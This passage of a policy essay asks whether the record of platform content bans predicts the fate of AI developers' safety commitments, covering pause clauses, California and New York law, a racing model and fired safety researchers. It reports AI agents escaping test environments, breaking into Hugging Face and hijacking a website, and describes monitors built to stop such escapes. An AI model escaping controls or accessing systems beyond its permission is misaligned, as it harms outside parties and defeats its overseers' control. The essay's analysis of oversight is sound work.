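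Besides keeping its ban on erotica, OpenAI has also tightened its practice. Fortune (2026) reported that, after the summer's escapes, the company introduced monitoring that alerts its safety and security staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour by a model and automatically pauses the activity if they cannot resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a similar system, which ends a task when a model seems to be trying to escape its test environment. These controls work without a fresh decision by executives each time, so commercial pressure is less likely to affect any single case, though either company could still switch its system off.

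Despite his criticism, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with holding to its position in a dispute with the US Department of War in early 2026. He places more hope in a company taking a stand on an issue it faces now than in its promise to take one later.

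## How far does the platform record carry over to AI developers?

Anyone who uses the content bans to forecast what will happen to AI safety commitments is reasoning by analogy, in three steps:

- Platforms seldom repealed bans on deepfakes but often failed to enforce them, and they openly dropped several other bans. Much of the difference came from what a rule cost, how likely a breach was to come out and who could punish it.
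- AI developers are in a similar position with their safety commitments.
- So the commitments will probably go the same way.

The record supports the claim about platforms fairly well, although it covers only fourteen bans. The claim that AI developers are in a similar position is much less certain.

### What a promise costs

Banning deepfakes removed a small part of what Reddit and Twitter offered. A pause clause affects a developer's core product, because a developer that stops training its next model has nothing new to sell when a rival releases one. The closest platform case is OnlyFans, which announced a ban on most of its business and withdrew it within a week.

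Most safety commitments require far less of a company than a pause does. According to Williams and Freund, when Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it kept an officer to oversee compliance, an anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and a yearly outside review of its main procedures. A company can do all three without delaying a model.

Another difference is that a content ban burdens a site from its first day, while a pause clause burdens a developer only if a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready. The burden may then be large and sudden. Anthropic's clause lasted 29 months but is not known to have required a pause in that time. Comparing those 29 months with Tumblr's four years without nudity would overstate how well the clause held up, because Tumblr's rule was a burden throughout.

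In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" threshold in its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It also paused some other model work. OpenAI did this while competing closely with Anthropic and preparing to sell shares to the public, which counts against the view that a developer will drop any promise once keeping it hurts its business.

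However, OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the same time. By 9 September, about three weeks later, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) was asking why OpenAI had deployed Astra after acknowledging that it was harder to monitor. Outsiders could not easily tell whether the company had finished the safeguards it thought necessary or had settled for less.

### What outsiders can see

Most of a developer's failures happen on its own computers, where no reporter can search for them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Representative Greg Casar of Texas asked OpenAI and Anthropic for logs. Neither company released them, according to his office, and he told both that their answers were insufficient. In a separate case, outside researchers suggested that OpenAI had known by June that its agents had hijacked a German website, and Senator Blumenthal asked why the company had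 not disclosed it.

A breach is harder to hide when it reaches someone else's computers, as the one at Hugging Face did. A skipped test leaves no evidence on outside computers, and is probably harder to detect than a deepfake on Discord, where the first documented lapse came after more than five years.

### Who is harmed, and when

The American removal law depends on complaints from people who have already been harmed, such as a woman whose face appears in a sexual deepfake. AI developers' safety frameworks mostly cover disasters that have not happened, so there are no victims to report them. *California SB 53* (2025), AGORA's text of the state's law on the most capable AI models, defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

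Late enforcement also helps less with AI than with platform content. Pornhub acted years late when it removed millions of videos in December 2020, but the removal still helped the people in them. A developer that starts guarding a model's weights after a thief has copied them gains very little.

AI developers have a stronger reason to keep their security promises than platforms had to keep their deepfake bans, because a company whose model weights were stolen would lose its most valuable property. Platforms seldom suffered from hosting deepfakes unless someone exposed it. A developer's promise to protect strangers from misuse of its model depends more on outside pressure, as those bans did.

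### How many rivals must agree

Reddit could remove deepfakes from its own site without anyone else's agreement, even if some reappeared elsewhere. But if one AI developer pauses while a rival trains an equally dangerous model, most of the danger remains. The developer can therefore argue that dropping its promise serves safety. Platforms had no such argument for allowing deepfakes. The Pornhub employee who objected that removing videos "hurts us" was defending only the company's business.

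This makes a pause clause more like Tumblr's ban on nudity than Reddit's ban on deepfakes. Thoughtful people will publicly defend repealing the clause, so a developer has less reason to keep it in writing while quietly ignoring it.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to show how competition can push teams towards a disaster that none of them wants. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and µ, and then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

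A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose that all the teams have chosen the same s, and one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/µ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and those wins have become riskier, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which gives

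s = µ/(en)

or complete safety if that figure is above 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. It rises with the number of teams and with enmity. It falls as µ rises, because when teams differ widely in ability, skimping on safety seldom changes who wins.

If two bitter rivals have e = 1 and µ = 1, both settle at s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each still wins half the time, as it would if both were completely safe, so neither gains from the risk. If one team chose complete safety and the other stayed at s = 0.5, the careful team's chance of winning would fall to one in eight, but the chance of disaster would fall only to about 44%. A law requiring both teams to be completely safe would remove the danger and leave each with an even chance of winning.

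These numbers illustrate Anthropic's case against pausing alone, and they are also a good argument for regulation. They are based on the assumption that the rival does not respond to the careful team's example, which Anthropic's critics dispute.

The model's most surprising result is that the race is usually more dangerous when the teams know more. The table shows the chance of disaster in races with µ = 2, calculated from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*.

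| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on how far ahead it is of the second team. It can take every precaution if its lead is at least e, but has to give up some safety if the second team is closer. Similarly, having a clear lead is one of the two situations in which Anthropic still promises to delay under its current policy. The result also suggests a drawback of laws that make developers publish what their models can do, because each company would learn how close its rivals are.

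There are several reasons not to take the percentages literally. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out differences in how hostile particular teams are to each other, uncertainty about how safe a project is, and gradual adjustment during the race. A participant in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected that an AI may need to be safe in some respects to work at all, and proposed adding a government regulator to the model.

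Another weakness is that the model has only one race with one finish. Real developers release models every few months, so customers, staff and governments can punish a careless company before its next release. Publishing information could then reduce the danger by exposing bad practice. The model leaves out this effect because it includes no one outside the race. It explains why a promise that one company makes alone is fragile, but it can't be used to predict how long such a promise will last, because nobody can measure µ or e.

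### Who can impose a loss

Card companies could stop most of a website's income and lose little by doing so. No outside enforcer is in that position with AI developers. Developers rely on cloud providers for computing, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested in leading developers, and some of these providers build competing models. A provider that cut off a developer for breaking a safety promise would lose revenue and damage its own investment.

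Large customers can take their business elsewhere, but not necessarily in support of safety. The US Department of War pressured Anthropic in early 2026 because it objected to the company's limits. An insurer could charge a careless developer more, but would first have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. METR, which had more access than an insurer normally would, doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a rise in that risk.

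Some investors objected to OpenAI's plan for erotica, but they have less reason to oppose the release of a more capable model, because they invested to fund such models.

Employees are the most promising enforcers of AI developers' safety commitments. They know what happens inside the company, and the best researchers are hard to replace, so their resignations would worry a developer much more than a content moderator's would have worried Pornhub's owners. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if it had not paused some work in August. Its heads of ethics and of safety systems had already left.

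But employees who object may lose their jobs. In February 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan for erotica, according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false". OpenAI shelved the plan the following month, so firing her did not end the internal opposition.

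A larger dispute followed in October, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company did not say which information was involved.

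Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI possible to monitor. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

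Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the research group Redwood Research. The three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. The disappearing messages do not show whether this is true. An employer can reasonably object when staff leave no record of conversations about its work, but staff who fear retaliation have an obvious reason to do so.

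Even if OpenAI's account is right, its other employees now know that three researchers lost their jobs in a dispute over contact with outsiders. Some will probably be more cautious with the next evaluator. The three researchers feared that the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

California's SB 53 would give such employees only limited protection. It forbids developers to retaliate against staff who assess or manage the most serious risks and who report a substantial danger or a violation of the law to the state attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, or colleagues with the authority to investigate. It does not cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR.

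Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Casar, wrote to OpenAI about the dismissals on 29 October. Citing The New York Times, they said that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If that is accurate, the company did not act on an early warning from its own employees. Staff seem to have more influence when many of them are ready to leave than when a few raise a concern internally.

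### What the law now requires

Several laws now support safety commitments, but most let the developer decide what to promise. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires each large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The duty applies to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing power. The framework must cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, cybersecurity and the use of outside assessors. The statute does not set the thresholds or require a developer to stop when a model crosses one. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the bill as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

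Under SB 53, a developer can therefore delete a clause it finds too burdensome, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification. Anthropic repealed its pause clause less than two months after the law took effect. Williams and Freund note that it has also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. A court might decide that Anthropic is legally required to follow only that document, and that its more ambitious Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary promise.

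A broader rule in SB 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless they spoke reasonably and in good faith. A company that left a promise on its website while secretly ignoring it could break this rule. No comparable rule applied specifically to deepfake bans in 2018, although the Federal Trade Commission later used general consumer law against Pornhub's owner. Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and much of the evidence will be confidential. Developers send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but the law exempts those summaries from public records requests.

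Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. Losing control of a model is one ground for reporting, but only if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face break-in would probably qualify only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, and the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

New York's legislature originally went further. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, barred developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but said it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements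 for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed a replacement that closely follows California's law.

The replacement, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), drops the ban on unreasonably risky releases. It requires developers to publish and follow their own frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours. The largest fines are now a tenth of the original amounts, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). New York narrowed its rule about three months after adopting it, faster than any developer is known to have narrowed a major commitment.

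Governor Hochul said New York could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The state's financial regulator has broad powers to write rules under the RAISE Act. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the Act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Large developers must register by 1 January 2027, when the Act takes effect.

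The European Union's AI Act comes closer to setting the content of developers' commitments. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents, regardless of their own policies. The EU's code of practice gives more detail on how to do this, though developers still define much of what counts as an acceptable risk. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission had gained the power that month to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large developer, 3% of turnover is a far greater threat than California's $1 million penalty.

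The United States has no equivalent federal law. According to Transformer, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals by 4 December 2026, each of which would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The third is Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. None would override stronger state laws.

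### Five predictions

If the analogy with platforms holds, it should predict which safety commitments fail and how. The table compares five predictions with the developers' record up to early December 2026.

| Prediction | Developers' record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Costly clauses go before cheap ones | Anthropic dropped its pause clause but kept its compliance officer and reporting channel; OpenAI acted on a costly limit in August | Supported, with an exception |
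| Wording outlasts enforcement | Anthropic repealed its pause clause before any known breach of it | Contradicted in this case, mostly untested elsewhere |
| Clauses become conditional on rivals | Anthropic and OpenAI both added exceptions for careless competitors | Supported |
| Duties backed by law last longest | California's law is eleven months old and New York's has not taken effect | Untested |
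| Pauses made under pressure end when it eases | Anthropic announced its latest pauses on 30 November | Untested |

The two supported predictions deserve only modest confidence, because the people who made them already knew what Anthropic and OpenAI had done. OpenAI's rewritten Preparedness Framework will be a fairer test. If the company keeps an expensive limit on its most dangerous models and removes the exception for rivals, both predictions will have failed.

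The prediction about wording is the hardest to check, because someone with METR's level of access would have to compare what a company wrote with what it did. The pause clause may also be a poor test, because reputable people defended its repeal.

A legal duty to publish frameworks could outlast the promises in them. Developers could keep covering all ten subjects that California requires while promising less in each new version.

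The prediction about pressure is based on Pornhub, which allegedly relaxed its enforcement once the danger of fines had passed. If Anthropic resumes pretraining on time in January, that alone will prove little, because the safety work might be finished. Evidence that Anthropic resumed without meeting its own criteria would support the prediction.

### How the analogy could mislead

The platform record may be too pessimistic a guide to AI developers' commitments. Reddit's managers had little reason to fear that deepfakes would harm them, whereas many people who run AI companies say their products could cause a catastrophe, and some of their employees took their jobs to prevent one. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed work in 2026 at some loss to themselves, and Anthropic did so after deleting the clause that would have required it. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so an agreement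 among them is easier to imagine than one among all the websites that could host a deepfake. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, having fewer teams and less enmity between them usually makes the race safer.

The platform record could also be too hopeful a guide. Counting both lapses and repeals, an estimated half of the platforms' bans had stopped working within about three years and nine months. Those failures hurt many people, but each did limited damage and left time to make corrections before the next one. If a commitment is meant to prevent a catastrophe, a single failure might be enough to allow it.

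The temptation to break a promise may grow as well. Deepfakes were never a large part of Reddit's or Twitter's business, so the cost of banning them stayed small for years. But having the best AI model becomes more valuable as models can do more paid work, including research that helps build the next model. A developer may have kept its promises when breaking them would have gained it a few weeks' lead, but that doesn't show what it would do when the same lead is worth far more.
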